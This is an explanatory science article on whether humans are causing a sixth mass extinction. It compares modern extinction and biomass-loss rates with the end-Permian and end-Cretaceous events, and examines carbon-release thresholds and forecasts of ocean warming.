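Species are probably dying out faster today than they did, on average, during most past mass extinctions. But people have so far wiped out a small share of all species, while each of the five mass extinctions removed about three quarters or more.

The broadest comparison of how fast all known causes have damaged the biosphere ranks humanity second, behind only the asteroid that ended the Cretaceous. Thomas Wong Hearing, Mark Williams and 21 colleagues published it in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* on 2 December 2026. One of the colleagues, Anthony Barnosky, led the 2011 study of whether a sixth mass extinction had begun. The team cautions that no past crisis is directly comparable with the present one.

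### How the ranking works

Wong Hearing and colleagues combined only published estimates. According to Lenz (2026), in *Nur der Dinosaurier-Asteroid zerstörte die Natur schneller als der Mensch*, they included only episodes that affected the whole world and left a readable trace in the rocks. This excludes, for example, the exchange of animals between North and South America, which changed only two continents. The published version compares 31 episodes, one more than the preprint of April 2026.

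Some of the episodes are gains. The preprint divides the causes into two kinds:

- **Transient disruptors**, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, last 800,000 years on average and usually leave fewer species and less living matter behind.
- **Persistent disruptors**, such as the first land plants, never go away. Their main effects took 160 million years on average, and all five in the data eventually enriched the biosphere.

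The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how long each episode took, with a best figure and a range.
2. Estimate the percentage change in species, genera, biomass and plant growth, wherever there are data.
3. Divide each change by the duration to get a rate in per cent per million years.

The researchers consider the damage humans have done so far, their likely effects by 2100 and their possible effects by 3100. The projections cover two scenarios, business as usual and careful stewardship.

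Globaïa's *Biosphere Disruptors*, an interactive guide to the data, ranks the episodes by their fastest rate of loss. The human damage so far comes second, the two business-as-usual projections third and fourth, and the end-Permian extinction fifth.

The projections rank below the damage so far, even though Wong Hearing and Williams (2026) wrote in *Humans are the second fastest driver of biosphere degradation in Earth history* that business as usual could speed up the damage over the next century and millennium. A much larger loss can have a lower average rate if it happens over a longer period. For example, if people eliminated 10% of species in 250 years and a total of 30% in 1,250 years, the total loss would triple while the average rate fell by 40%.

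### Why the present looks both faster and smaller

Palaeontologists usually give extinctions as percentages, while ecologists use extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). Wong Hearing and colleagues convert one to the other with a simple formula:

E/MSY = share of species lost × 1,000,000 ÷ duration in years

The end-Permian extinction removed about 95% of species in an estimated 60,000 years, which gives 0.95 × 1,000,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 16 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The researchers give roughly 15, and for the present they use a figure of more than 100 from the 2023 update of the planetary boundaries. By this measure, the extinction rate during the largest known mass extinction was about a sixth of today's.

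The size of an extinction depends on both its rate and how long it lasts. At 100 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), 0.01% of species die out each year. Over 150 years that adds up to 1.5%, a fiftieth of the 75% loss that defines a mass extinction. The end-Permian extinction had a lower rate, but it lasted 400 times as long as that 150-year period.

If the extinction rate stayed at 100 E/MSY, 75% of species would be gone in about 7,500 to 14,000 years. The lower figure assumes that the same number of species die out every year. The higher one assumes that each surviving species faces a constant yearly risk, so annual losses shrink as fewer species remain. Either period is very short in geological terms, so the present rate is high enough to cause a mass extinction if it lasts for thousands of years.

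The time it would take to lose 75% of species is uncertain because estimates of the extinction rate differ widely. At 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), the upper estimate from molluscs, it would take about 3,000 to 5,000 years. At 11 E/MSY, the rate of recorded extinctions among assessed species, it would take 70,000 to 130,000 years.

The simple formula makes large past extinctions look slower than they were. It divides the losses by the number of species at the start, as if all of them had remained at risk throughout. By the end of the Permian crisis, only about one species in 20 was left to lose. If each surviving species faced a constant risk, the rate is

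E/MSY = −ln(share surviving) × 1,000,000 ÷ duration in years

The corrected rate for the end-Permian extinction is 3.0 × 1,000,000 ÷ 60,000, or 50 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The correction barely changes the present rate, because nearly all species are still alive. It therefore reduces the ratio of today's rate to the end-Permian rate from six to about two.

The end-Permian duration is also very uncertain. Anthropology.net gives it as 60,000 years, give or take 48,000. The table shows how much this matters.

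| Episode | Species lost | Duration (years) | E/MSY, simple formula | E/MSY, constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Cretaceous | 76% | 25 | 30,000 | 57,000 |
| End-Permian, shortest | 95% | 12,000 | 79 | 250 |
| End-Permian, best estimate | 95% | 60,000 | 16 | 50 |
| End-Permian, longest | 95% | 108,000 | 9 | 28 |
| Present | 1.5% | 150 | 100 | 100 |

The end-Permian extinction may therefore have been faster than the present one, even on average. It is much more certain that the extinction caused by the asteroid was faster. Its rate was hundreds of times today's if the species died out over 25 years, and would still have been several times today's if they died out over 2,500.

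### Short and long measuring windows

Extinction rates averaged over long periods can hide short bursts of extinction. Suppose that species die out at 1 E/MSY for a million years, but an extra 10% disappear during one 1,000-year stretch. In that stretch, the extra losses alone amount to 100 E/MSY, the same as the figure for today. Averaged over the million years, they raise the rate only from 1 to 1.1 E/MSY.

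Most of the fossil record is too coarse to reveal such bursts. *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* reports that the record of the five mass extinctions often can't reliably resolve intervals shorter than hundreds of thousands to millions of years, though a few unusually complete rock sequences do better. It also reports that palaeontologists increasingly see extinction events as a series of pulses. If half of the end-Permian losses came in a single pulse of 1,000 years, the rate during that pulse was at least 475 E/MSY.

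The end-Cretaceous extinction avoids this problem because researchers know its cause, an asteroid impact. Climate models suggest that the worst darkness and cold lasted about 20 to 30 years, so Wong Hearing and colleagues use that as the extinction's duration. Fossils alone could not have shown that the losses happened so quickly. The impact may stand out among ancient causes partly because it is the only one whose effects researchers can time in years.

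A small, fast crisis might also leave no trace. If 1.5% of species had vanished in 150 years in the middle of the Jurassic, nobody could find it in the rocks. "Second fastest in Earth history" therefore means second fastest among episodes large enough to detect, and the present losses of species are probably not yet that large.

In 2011, Barnosky and colleagues calculated mammal extinction rates over windows of many different lengths. The highest rate in the past thousand years was about 24 E/MSY with 1,000-year windows and 693 with single-year windows, an almost 30-fold difference due only to the choice of window. Even the lower rate was well above their fossil average of 1.8, and above the peak of about 9 they found for the large-mammal extinctions of the last ice age.

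They also calculated how fast species would have died out if each of the five mass extinctions had taken only 500 years. Losing 75% of species in that time means a rate of 1,500 E/MSY, far above the rate for any group of vertebrates since the year 1500. Geologists estimate that the mass extinctions took much longer, which implies lower rates, and mammals, birds and amphibians have been dying out faster than those. The modern rate is therefore higher than the long-term averages of past mass extinctions, but lower than the fastest rates they could have reached.

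Projections of when a group would lose 75% of its species depend heavily on which species die out and how quickly. If every threatened amphibian, bird and mammal disappeared within a century and losses continued at that rate, each group would lose 75% of its species in about 240 to 540 years. If only the critically endangered species died out, over 500 years, a 75% loss would take roughly 4,500 to 11,000 years. The first scenario is extreme, since many threatened species will probably survive the century.

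Barnosky thought the exact speed mattered little. In Mongabay's *World's sixth mass extinction still preventable* (2011), he said that losing most threatened species would bring about a sixth mass extinction "even if their disappearance is stretched out over the next 1,000 years". This is sensible because a thousand years is too short for evolution to replace many species. But threatened species are a minority in most groups, so other species would also have to die out to reach the 75% threshold.

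### What puts humans in second place

The ranking uses whichever loss was fastest, whether of species, genera, biomass or plant growth. Globaïa gives the present human rate as hundreds of thousands of per cent per million years. Even at 200,000%, the loss in the 175 years since about 1850 would be 35%. No credible estimate of species extinctions comes close to that, so humanity's second place must be based on biomass or plant growth.

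Wild land mammals show how such a high rate can arise. According to the preprint, they have lost about 60% of their biomass since 1850, which is equivalent to 340,000% per million years. A rate of 100 E/MSY is 10,000% per million years, and the end-Permian rate of species loss was about 1,600% per million years. The end-Permian rate of biomass loss is far below the human rate for every published duration of that extinction.

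However, these figures for modern losses exclude the plants and animals that people control. Wong Hearing and Williams measure "naturally available" biomass and plant growth, excluding the part that people take. The total weight of mammals, including livestock and people, has roughly tripled since 1850, so by that measure the present would be a period of rapid gain.

Comparisons of plant growth have the same problem. After the end-Permian extinction, land plant growth fell by roughly 70%, from 54–63 billion tonnes of carbon a year to about 13–20 billion. Wong Hearing and colleagues compare this with the 30% of plant growth that people now appropriate, but much of that share still grows before people harvest it. Matej and colleagues estimate that land use prevents only about 2% of potential growth.

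It makes sense to count harvested crops as a loss to the biosphere, because most wild species can't live on what people have already eaten. But palaeontologists can't subtract what a dominant species ate from ancient plant growth, so present and past losses can't be compared directly on this measure. When both are measured the same way, the end-Permian collapse in plant growth was many times deeper than the present loss.

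### Changing the durations

Globaïa's guide lets users adjust each duration within its published range. If every duration is set to its maximum, humans move up to first place. If only the human duration is lengthened, the end-Permian extinction rises to second and humans fall to third.

Humans come first in one of these tests because the asteroid's time range is much wider than the human one. It runs from the seconds of the impact to the tens or hundreds of thousands of years that mammals needed to recover. But recovery time doesn't measure how long the killing took, so this test gives no reason to think that people are doing damage faster than the asteroid did.

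Humans fall to third place if the count starts with the first extinctions of large animals instead of the industrial era. That would be a fair starting point for human impact, but the count should then include the earlier losses too. Large-animal biomass fell by an estimated 92–95% over 50,000 years, based on genomes. That is about 1,900% per million years, close to the end-Permian rate for species. Over this longer window, humans and the end-Permian are roughly tied for second place, although biomass loss and species loss are hard to compare.

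Humanity's second-place ranking is therefore fairly secure for wild biomass since 1850. Its ranking for species could change with a different estimate of the modern rate, a shorter estimated duration for the end-Permian extinction or a different formula.

### The past 66 million years

Jack Hatfield of the University of York and colleagues avoided some of these problems by focusing mainly on the size of extinctions. Their 2025 review compared human-caused extinctions with earlier events since the end-Cretaceous, because the plants and animals of that time most resemble today's. They count human impact from about 130,000 years ago, a longer window than most used for modern extinctions, which includes the large mammals of the last ice age.

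They conclude that present losses are far smaller than those in the end-Cretaceous extinction but have probably exceeded those in most later events. The possible exception is the Eocene–Oligocene transition about 34 million years ago, when the world cooled and ice sheets grew in Antarctica.

That event was severe in some places. Western Europe lost up to 77% of its native species of even-toed hoofed mammals within about a million years. But fewer than 15% of species of foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells, died out at the boundary itself. Losses at sea were spread over at least a million years, and perhaps 14 million for some groups. This makes it hard to say how large the event was, or even whether it was a single event.

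Comparisons with past extinctions depend on which group of organisms is counted. During the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, volcanic carbon raised global temperatures by more than 5°C. Between 33% and 65% of seafloor foraminifera species disappeared, but there is little sign of extinctions among land mammals or plants. Humans have caused almost the opposite pattern, with heavy losses among large land mammals and island birds and few known losses on the deep seafloor. The present would therefore rank far above the thermal maximum by mammal losses but below it by foraminifera losses.

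Hatfield and colleagues' conclusion is therefore a judgement about mixed evidence, not a measurement. It is still more informative than a single rate, because it covers losses that have already happened and doesn't require extrapolating a short record thousands of years ahead. In *Humans are pushing life on Earth toward the next mass extinction*, Hatfield calls the present pace of change "unlike anything we know of in the past 66 million years". The words "we know of" matter because the rock record could easily miss a burst of change that lasted only a few centuries.

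### Which species become fossils

Doug Erwin, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, objects that the modern and ancient figures cover different kinds of species. The percentages for past mass extinctions come mostly from common, widespread sea animals with hard shells. Erwin told *The Atlantic* in 2017 that almost no animals of that kind have died out so far.

The records support Erwin on this point. Douglas McCauley and colleagues reported in 2015 that the Red List contained only 15 marine animal extinctions in about 500 years. Most recorded extinctions were on islands or in fresh water, and a palaeontologist millions of years from now would probably never find a fossil of a snail that lived in one Hawaiian valley. An event that removes three quarters of widespread clam species is much worse than one that removes the same share of island snail species, because species that live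 across whole oceans are very hard to drive extinct.

In 2016, Roy Plotnick, Felisa Smith and Kathleen Lyons found that fewer than 9% of threatened mammal species have a known fossil record, compared with 20% of other mammal species. Counting only species with a fossil record cut the expected size of the present extinction by about half. A 1.5% loss is already a small fraction of a mass extinction, so halving it changes the comparison little. The correction could be much greater for marine species.

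The same bias probably makes the ancient figures too low, because past crises must also have killed many rare species that left no fossils. Correcting for it would make the five mass extinctions look even worse compared with the present.

Erwin also thinks conservation would be pointless once a mass extinction had begun, because he sees such an event as a chain of failures, like a power cut that spreads through a grid. The World Economic Forum's *A sixth mass extinction is underway* (2017) sums up this view as the claim that, if we were in a mass extinction, the world would already be over.

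This part of the argument is weaker. It fits the end-Cretaceous extinction, when the sky went dark soon after the impact. But an extinction that took 60,000 years could have had a long early stage in which most species were still alive. Whether ecosystems fail suddenly or gradually is a biological question that we can't settle by calling something a "mass extinction". Erwin's point about fossils holds either way. Nobody has shown that present losses have reached the widespread and abundant species that past mass extinctions killed.

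### Could people drive record gains?

Wong Hearing and colleagues also argue that people could enrich the biosphere faster than anything in Earth's history. They point to places where people already seem to help. Indigenous Australians have long burned small patches of desert, which leaves a mixture of habitats for plants, lizards and mammals. Around the Mediterranean, grazing and clearing maintain open cork-oak woodland with many species. The researchers also propose more varied farming, restored land and protected areas on the high seas.

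The claim of a record also depends on dividing by time. Life's great natural gains each took at least 40 million years, so their rates are tiny. Suppose the spread of plants onto land increased total biomass 80-fold, roughly the ratio of today's total biomass to marine biomass. Even if this took only 40 million years, the gain was about 200% per million years. A gain of just 1% in 1,000 years equals 1,000% per million years, five times as fast.

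People could therefore break the record with an improvement that hardly anyone would notice, or by repairing damage. If wild land mammals recovered from 20 million tonnes to 50 million over the next 1,000 years, their total weight would grow at a rate of 150,000% per million years, but it would only return to the lower estimate for 1850.

A record for new species would be much harder to set. A 1% gain would require about 20,000 species beyond the 2 million now known, plus replacements for any that died out in the meantime. The preprint cites Chris Thomas's count of only about six to eight new hybrid crop species that people have helped create. It also treats new species as a small gain within a larger loss.

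Elsewhere, the researchers set a higher standard, defining the planet's capacity to support life by its variety of species, biomass, plant growth and resilience together. They warn that a gain in only one of these is not enough. By that standard, a large increase in wild mammals or forest would be welcome but would not match what land plants or flowering plants did.

The natural examples are also less encouraging than they look. All five persistent disruptors in the data eventually made the biosphere richer, but five is a small sample, and it could not include a lasting change that ended life on Earth, because nobody would be here to study it. Wong Hearing and colleagues acknowledge that a runaway greenhouse climate would also persist, and that people could do lasting harm instead of good.

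## Could land clearing, warming and ocean change cause a mass extinction?

Land clearing, warming and ocean change could cause a mass extinction, but probably only if warming reached roughly 10°C or several severe pressures continued together for centuries. Warming and a loss of oxygen helped kill most marine species at the end of the Permian. Current policies lead to much less than 10°C of warming, and no single pressure people now put on wildlife is close to killing three quarters of species.

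### Clearing, hunting and introduced species

Land clearing does most of its harm by leaving small, isolated populations that a single bad year can wipe out. Displaced animals often can't move into the remaining habitat because other members of their species already occupy it.

The species–area relationship, S = cA^z, where S is the number of species and A is the area of habitat, gives a rough estimate of eventual losses. Wong Hearing and colleagues report that primary vegetation, which people have not cleared, covered about 70% of the land in 1850 and less than 40% in 2000. If wild species could live nowhere else and z is 0.25, about 80% of land species should survive (0.4^0.25 ≈ 0.8) and about 20% should eventually die out.

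That is about twice the share of species that IPBES considers short of habitat. The formula gives a high figure here because it assumes that no species can live on any other land, although many live in regrown forest, pasture or gardens. It also has the upward bias that He and Hubbell found.

The table applies the formula to much more extreme clearing.

| Original habitat left | Species lost, z = 0.15 | Species lost, z = 0.25 | Species lost, z = 0.35 |
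|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 53% | 65% |
| 1% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

If z is 0.25, people would have to destroy 99.6% of all wild habitat to eliminate 75% of land species. Converting nearly all wild land could therefore cause, or nearly cause, a mass extinction on land, but leaving even a twentieth of it wild would probably prevent one. The ecologist Michael Rosenzweig has argued that the eventual loss would be much greater, because a smaller area also produces fewer new species. That effect would take far longer than the extinctions.

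Wong Hearing and colleagues estimate that 85–95% of species large enough to see live on land. An extinction event confined to land could therefore eliminate three quarters of these species and still look minor in the fossil record of shelled sea animals.

Hunting usually slows when the prey becomes too rare to be worth the effort. It can still drive a species extinct if rarity raises the price, as with rhino horn, or if people catch the animal by accident while pursuing a more common one. The vaquita, a small porpoise in the Gulf of California, is almost extinct because it drowns in nets set for fish and shrimp. But people don't hunt most beetles, snails or worms, so hunting and fishing alone could not wipe out three quarters of species.

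Introduced predators are dangerous for a similar reason. If they have plenty of other food, they don't starve when one prey species becomes rare. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around 1950, lived largely on common lizards while it eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. Diseases can likewise persist in species that tolerate them. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a fungal disease to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which are probably extinct.

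The species–area formula also gives an extreme upper limit on extinctions caused by introduced species. Suppose four equal continents, with a total area of A, share no species. Together they hold 4 × c(A/4)^0.25 species, or 2.8 times as many as a single continent of area A. If people mixed all four faunas completely, and the number of species then fell to what the single continent can support, 65% of species would disappear. Mountains, deserts and climate zones would prevent complete mixing, and competition usually takes a very long time to eliminate a widespread species.

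### The end-Permian extinction, step by step

The end-Permian extinction is the clearest case of a carbon release leading to the death of most species. It began with eruptions in Siberia, and the warming that followed changed conditions in the sea and on land.

**Volcanic carbon.** Seth Burgess and colleagues dated the Siberian rocks in 2017 and found that lava had been erupting for about 300,000 years before the extinction. Species began to die out when magma started spreading sideways underground. The magma baked sediments, probably including coal, and drove carbon gases out of them.

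Limestone from the time records a surge of carbon. Organic matter contains relatively little carbon-13, the heavier of carbon's two stable forms, so its carbon lowers the share of carbon-13 in seawater and in the limestone that forms there. That share fell by 4 to 7 parts per thousand in 40 places around the world, according to a review cited in Rothman's *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017). *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) reports that carbon dioxide may have reached about 4,000 parts per million, roughly ten times today's level.

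Temperatures rose by more than 10°C. The main evidence is the mix of oxygen isotopes in the tooth-like fossils of conodonts, small eel-like animals. This mix depends on the temperature of the water the animals lived in.

**Loss of ocean oxygen.** Warm water holds less oxygen. A warm surface layer is also lighter and mixes less with the water below, so less oxygen reaches the deep sea. Uranium isotopes in limestone are evidence of past oxygen loss, because more uranium-238 settles into the seabed when oxygen is scarce. *Earth system instability amplified biogeochemical oscillations following the end-Permian mass extinction* uses these isotopes to show that oxygen-free conditions spread widely and returned several times.

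In computer simulations, 10°C of warming and an 80% loss of ocean oxygen reproduce about half of the regional extinctions. The simulations also predict heavier losses near the poles than in the tropics, which matches the fossil record. This is good evidence that heat and lack of oxygen caused much of the extinction, but it leaves a large part to be explained by other causes. A mass extinction also doesn't require completely oxygen-free seas. Raia and colleagues note that these didn't develop until 200,000 to 250,000 years after the end-Triassic extinction.

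**Acidification.** Carbon dioxide forms an acid in seawater and uses up the carbonate that many animals need for their shells. Matthew Clarkson and colleagues estimated in 2015, from boron isotopes in limestone, that ocean pH fell by up to 0.7. The size of the fall is uncertain because the calculation depends on the chemistry of seawater 252 million years ago. Corals and other animals with heavy skeletons and little control over their body chemistry suffered especially badly, which also suggests acidification.

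Forests disappeared across much of the world, especially at low latitudes, probably because of heat, drought and acid rain. Fossil plants, charcoal and eroded soil record the damage, and coal stopped forming for about 10 million years. Raia and colleagues report that the decline on land started before the marine extinction, so events at sea were not its only cause. Mercury from land rose to as much as 100 times its normal level. In 2025 Zhen Xu and colleagues argued that the loss of forests also kept the planet hot for about 5 million years, because fewer plants were left to remove carbon dioxide.

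The same changes are under way now, but on a much smaller scale.

| Change | End-Permian | So far today |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air | up to 4,000 parts per million | 426 parts per million |
| Warming | more than 10°C | about 1.4°C |
| Ocean oxygen | down about 80% in simulations | down about 2% since 1960 |
| Ocean pH | down by up to 0.7 | down by 0.1 |
| Forests | plant growth on land down about 70% | forest area down about a third |

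Wong Hearing and colleagues describe present deforestation as about half as severe as that of the end-Permian. This comparison makes sense for habitat loss but not for plant growth, which has fallen far less. They also cite forecasts that the ocean will lose 3–4% of its oxygen by 2100 and that serious oxygen shortages could become widespread within a thousand years.

### Human and ancient carbon releases

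People are releasing carbon faster than volcanoes did at the end of the Permian, but they have released far less in total. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year. Carbon makes up 12/44 of that weight, or 11.8 billion tonnes.

For the end-Permian, the table uses a 2021 estimate by Ying Cui and colleagues, who adjusted a climate model until it matched the isotopes and the fall in pH. The total for the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, in the second row, comes from Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, and the yearly rate comes from a 2016 study by Richard Zeebe and colleagues.

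| Release | Total carbon (billion tonnes) | Fastest rate (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| End-Permian | about 36,000 | about 5 |
| Thermal maximum, 56 million years ago | 2,000–6,000 | about 1 |
| People since 1850 | about 740 | 11.8 |

People have released about 2% as much carbon as was released in the end-Permian extinction. Matching that amount would take another 3,000 years at the present rate, and fossil fuels would almost certainly run out first. Common estimates of the carbon people could ever extract and burn are around 5,000 billion tonnes, though some are twice as high. Burning all of it could match or exceed the carbon release 56 million years ago.

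How much faster carbon is being emitted today than at the end of the Permian depends on the period over which the rates are averaged, as with extinction rates. SciTechDaily reports that the oceans are absorbing carbon about ten times faster than they did then. That figure comes from Rothman's reconstruction, which spreads the release smoothly over 60,000 years. Cui and colleagues' model includes shorter bursts, and today's emissions are only a little over twice as fast as those.

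Carbon released quickly makes surface water more acidic than the same amount released slowly. Carbonate on the seabed dissolves and neutralises much of the acid, but this takes roughly 10,000 years. There is time for this during a release spread over 100,000 years, but not during one that lasts a few centuries.

### Rothman's threshold

Daniel Rothman, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that the ocean's carbon cycle becomes unstable if too much carbon enters it too quickly. He thinks that beyond a certain point, the cycle itself greatly amplifies the original disturbance, whereas the usual view is that the ocean responds in proportion to the amount of carbon added.

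He derived the threshold in four steps:

1. He collected 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle from the past 542 million years, and recorded how much the carbon isotopes shifted in each and for how long.
2. He converted each shift into an amount of carbon, on the assumption that the carbon came from organic matter.
3. He compared these amounts with a natural limit. Normally about 23% of the carbon that enters the ocean ends up in the seabed as organic matter. If all of that returned to the water instead, the ocean would gain 23% more carbon than usual. Larger disturbances must have another source.
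4. He extended this limit to fast releases. He took 10,000 years as the time the ocean needs to correct its acidity and 140,000 years as the time a normal inflow needs to replace all the carbon in the ocean.

For a disturbance that grows steadily from zero, the critical share of the ocean's carbon is

0.23 × 10,000 ÷ (2 × 140,000) = 0.0082

The ocean contains about 38,000 billion tonnes of carbon, so the threshold is about 310 billion tonnes. The threshold is the same for any release that lasts much less than 10,000 years, because the ocean has too little time to respond. In *Characteristic disruptions of an excitable carbon cycle* (2019), Rothman obtained the same relationship between the threshold and the length of the release from a mathematical model of the carbon cycle.

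By 2017 the ocean had absorbed about 155 billion tonnes of carbon from human activities. In the projections Rothman used, the total for 2100 is just under 310 billion tonnes with the strictest emission cuts and about 540 billion with the highest emissions. The ocean now takes up around 3 billion tonnes a year, and at that rate it would cross the threshold around 2070.

This date is very uncertain. Rothman assumed the threshold could be off by 50% either way, so it could lie anywhere from 155 to 465 billion tonnes. The ocean may already have passed the lower figure, but at the present rate it would not reach the upper one until well into the next century.

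Rothman's limit also does not cleanly separate mass extinctions from milder events. Four of the five mass extinctions lie clearly above it, but so do four events that were not mass extinctions. One of these is the thermal maximum of 56 million years ago, when the extra carbon flow peaked at 41% of the normal inflow, compared with 44% for the end-Cretaceous extinction. Rothman suggests that some of the milder events released methane from the seabed, which contains so little carbon-13 that a smaller amount would explain the isotope record. This explanation is possible, but it was added after the fact.

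A carbon disturbance that occurred around the time of a mass extinction may not have caused it. An asteroid started the end-Cretaceous extinction, and the carbon cycle may have changed largely because so much plankton died. The carbon disturbance during the Late Devonian event was far below the limit. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* suggests that the same shock may do more damage when the climate and carbon cycle are already shifting from one state to another, which would be a problem for any fixed threshold.

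Rothman's argument is weakest where he extends it to modern emissions, because none of the 31 events was shorter than about 18,000 years. Even if he is right, the effects would take 10,000 years or more to play out, as he says in Physics World's *Oceans could have reached carbon threshold*. He writes in the 2017 paper that how this would happen "remains unknown". His work gives a reason to avoid large releases of carbon, but it doesn't show that crossing the threshold will lead to a mass extinction.

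### Penn and Deutsch's forecast for the sea

Justin Penn and Curtis Deutsch made a more direct forecast in *Avoiding ocean mass extinction from climate warming* (2022). They asked where marine animals would still get enough oxygen, since warming raises the amount they need and lowers the amount in the water.

Their model compares supply with demand. In its simplest form, the ratio for a given species is

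Φ = A × P × exp(E ÷ kT)

Here P is the pressure of oxygen in the water, T is the temperature in kelvin and k is a physical constant. A describes how well the species takes in oxygen relative to what it needs at rest, and E describes how steeply that need rises with temperature.

Suppose an active fish needs a ratio of at least 3 and the water where it lives now provides 3.5. With a typical value of E, 3°C of warming lowers the ratio by about 15%. If the water also loses 5% of its oxygen, the ratio falls to 2.8, and the fish can no longer live there.

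Penn and Deutsch took laboratory measurements for several dozen species and used them to simulate species with a similar range of tolerances. They mapped where each could live now and in a warmer ocean. A species counted as extinct once it had lost a critical share of its habitat, which they set at 50–70% so that the model matched the extinctions at the end of the Permian.

The researchers ran the model with two emission scenarios. For the higher one, Wong Hearing and colleagues report warming of 4.9 ± 1.4°C by 2100 and 10–18°C by 2300, while Inside Climate News' *The Current Rate of Ocean Warming Could Bring the Greatest Extinction* gives up to 4°C by 2100. In that scenario, extinctions from warming would rival those from all other human pressures on the sea by the end of this century, and by 2300 the losses would be comparable to those in the five mass extinctions.

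Holding warming near 2°C would cut the extinction risk by more than 70%. Losses would probably stay below 10% of marine species, according to *Mass extinction in oceans can be avoided by curbing fossil fuels* (Welch, 2022). The NZ Herald reports a loss of about 4% by 2100 under the low-emission scenario. Four percent of the sea's 2.2 million species would be nearly 90,000, far more than all recorded extinctions since 1500.

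Polar species face the greatest risk of global extinction because they have nowhere colder to go. The tropics would lose the most species locally, but many of those could survive by moving towards the poles. The University of Washington's *Unchecked global emissions on track to initiate mass extinction of marine life* (2022) ranks climate change as currently the fifth-greatest threat to marine species, behind overfishing, transport, coastal development and pollution.

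The forecast's greatest weakness is its estimate of how much habitat a species can lose before it goes extinct. Pinsky and Fredston point out in *A stark future for ocean life* that very few data exist to check this estimate, because overfishing, not climate, has caused most marine extinctions so far. On land, tigers have survived the loss of more than 90% of their range. The model was also fitted to the end-Permian extinction, so its agreement with the size of that extinction doesn't test it independently, though its agreement with the polar pattern does.

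The model leaves out acidification, which could make the real losses worse. But if acidification also killed many species in the Permian, Penn and Deutsch attributed too many of those deaths to heat and lack of oxygen and set their critical share too low, which would make the model overestimate losses. These two errors would partly cancel out. It is also uncertain how far species can move and whether they can evolve greater tolerance.

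### Where emissions are heading

In its latest assessment, the UN Environment Programme projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries fully implement their pledges (reported in Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026). Both figures are well below the 4.9°C in the high-emission scenario.

Deutsch told Welch that losses rise almost in a straight line, by a few percentage points for every half degree of warming. If 2°C kills about 10% of marine species, 2.8°C should kill about 14%. That would be a very serious loss, but less than a fifth of the 75% loss that marks a mass extinction. At the same rate, reaching 75% would take about 15°C of warming.

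In the high-emission scenario, yearly carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100. Actual fossil fuel emissions are almost flat, and the Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Pinsky and Fredston attribute the difference to climate policies and to slower economic growth than the scenario assumed.

Katz-Rosene (2026), in *Humanity will emit more CO2 in 2026 than any year before*, reports that emissions are now above every main scenario in the newest set prepared for climate models, including the one called "High". We can infer little about 2100 from this, because the scenarios differ mostly in later decades, but it is a poor start towards limiting warming to 2°C. Even the lowest feasible path now peaks at 1.7–1.8°C of warming, according to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*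 (2026). That path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

### Tipping points and a runaway greenhouse

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the Earth system keeps changing by itself. Possible examples include the loss of ice sheets, the release of carbon from thawing permafrost and the death of coral reefs. Some of these would add to warming, so the world could reach a given temperature with lower emissions than in simple projections. Most researchers expect permafrost to add tenths of a degree this century.

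Reefs matter more directly, because about a quarter of marine species depend on them for at least part of their lives. Many of those species can live elsewhere, so the loss of reefs would not kill them all. Raia and colleagues also mention methane frozen beneath the seabed, which might begin to escape after about 3°C of warming, but they say it is uncertain how much this would matter globally.

A runaway greenhouse would be far worse than any mass extinction, since it would boil away the oceans. Normally, a warming planet sends more heat into space until the heat it loses balances the sunlight it absorbs. In a very hot, steamy atmosphere, water vapour blocks so much heat that the amount escaping can't rise above about 280 watts per square metre. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps heating up.

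Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat but adds very little absorbed sunlight, so it can't easily push the planet over the limit. The margin is narrower than the current figure suggests because steam also absorbs sunlight. Colin Goldblatt and colleagues concluded in 2013 that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger a runaway greenhouse effect, but that human emissions are probably not enough to do so.

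Earth's history supports the view that burning fossil fuels would not cause a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate. Carbon dioxide levels were several times higher at the end of the Permian than they are now, and the oceans remained. The comparison isn't exact, because the Sun was about 2% fainter then. The climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and oil shale, would certainly cause a runaway. By 2013, he and his colleagues had concluded that it would not, although much of the planet would become too hot for people.

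### How the causes combine

Several causes could together kill 75% of species even if none did so alone. If clearing 90% of wild habitat killed 44% of land species, warming then killed 40% of the remainder, and hunting, pollution and introduced species killed a quarter of what was left, 25% of land species would survive (0.56 × 0.60 × 0.75). Each of these losses would be far greater than any that people have caused so far.

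This calculation assumes that the causes are independent. If they mostly threaten the same vulnerable species, fewer species will die out in total. But some causes make others worse. Raia and colleagues give the present pace of warming as 1°C in 50 years, which moves climate zones towards the poles by roughly 3 km a year. A forest snail could never keep up, and even a faster animal may be unable to cross 100 km of farmland to reach the next suitable forest.

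Raia and colleagues cite research that puts the warming needed for a mass extinction at 5.2°C, and argue that the threshold is probably lower now because people have broken up so much habitat. Their case for a lower threshold is convincing, but nobody has measured how much lower it is. The 5.2°C figure is itself doubtful, because the thermal maximum 56 million years ago brought 5–8°C of warming without a mass extinction. On land, Mark Urban estimated in 2015 that climate change under high emissions would threaten about a sixth of species.

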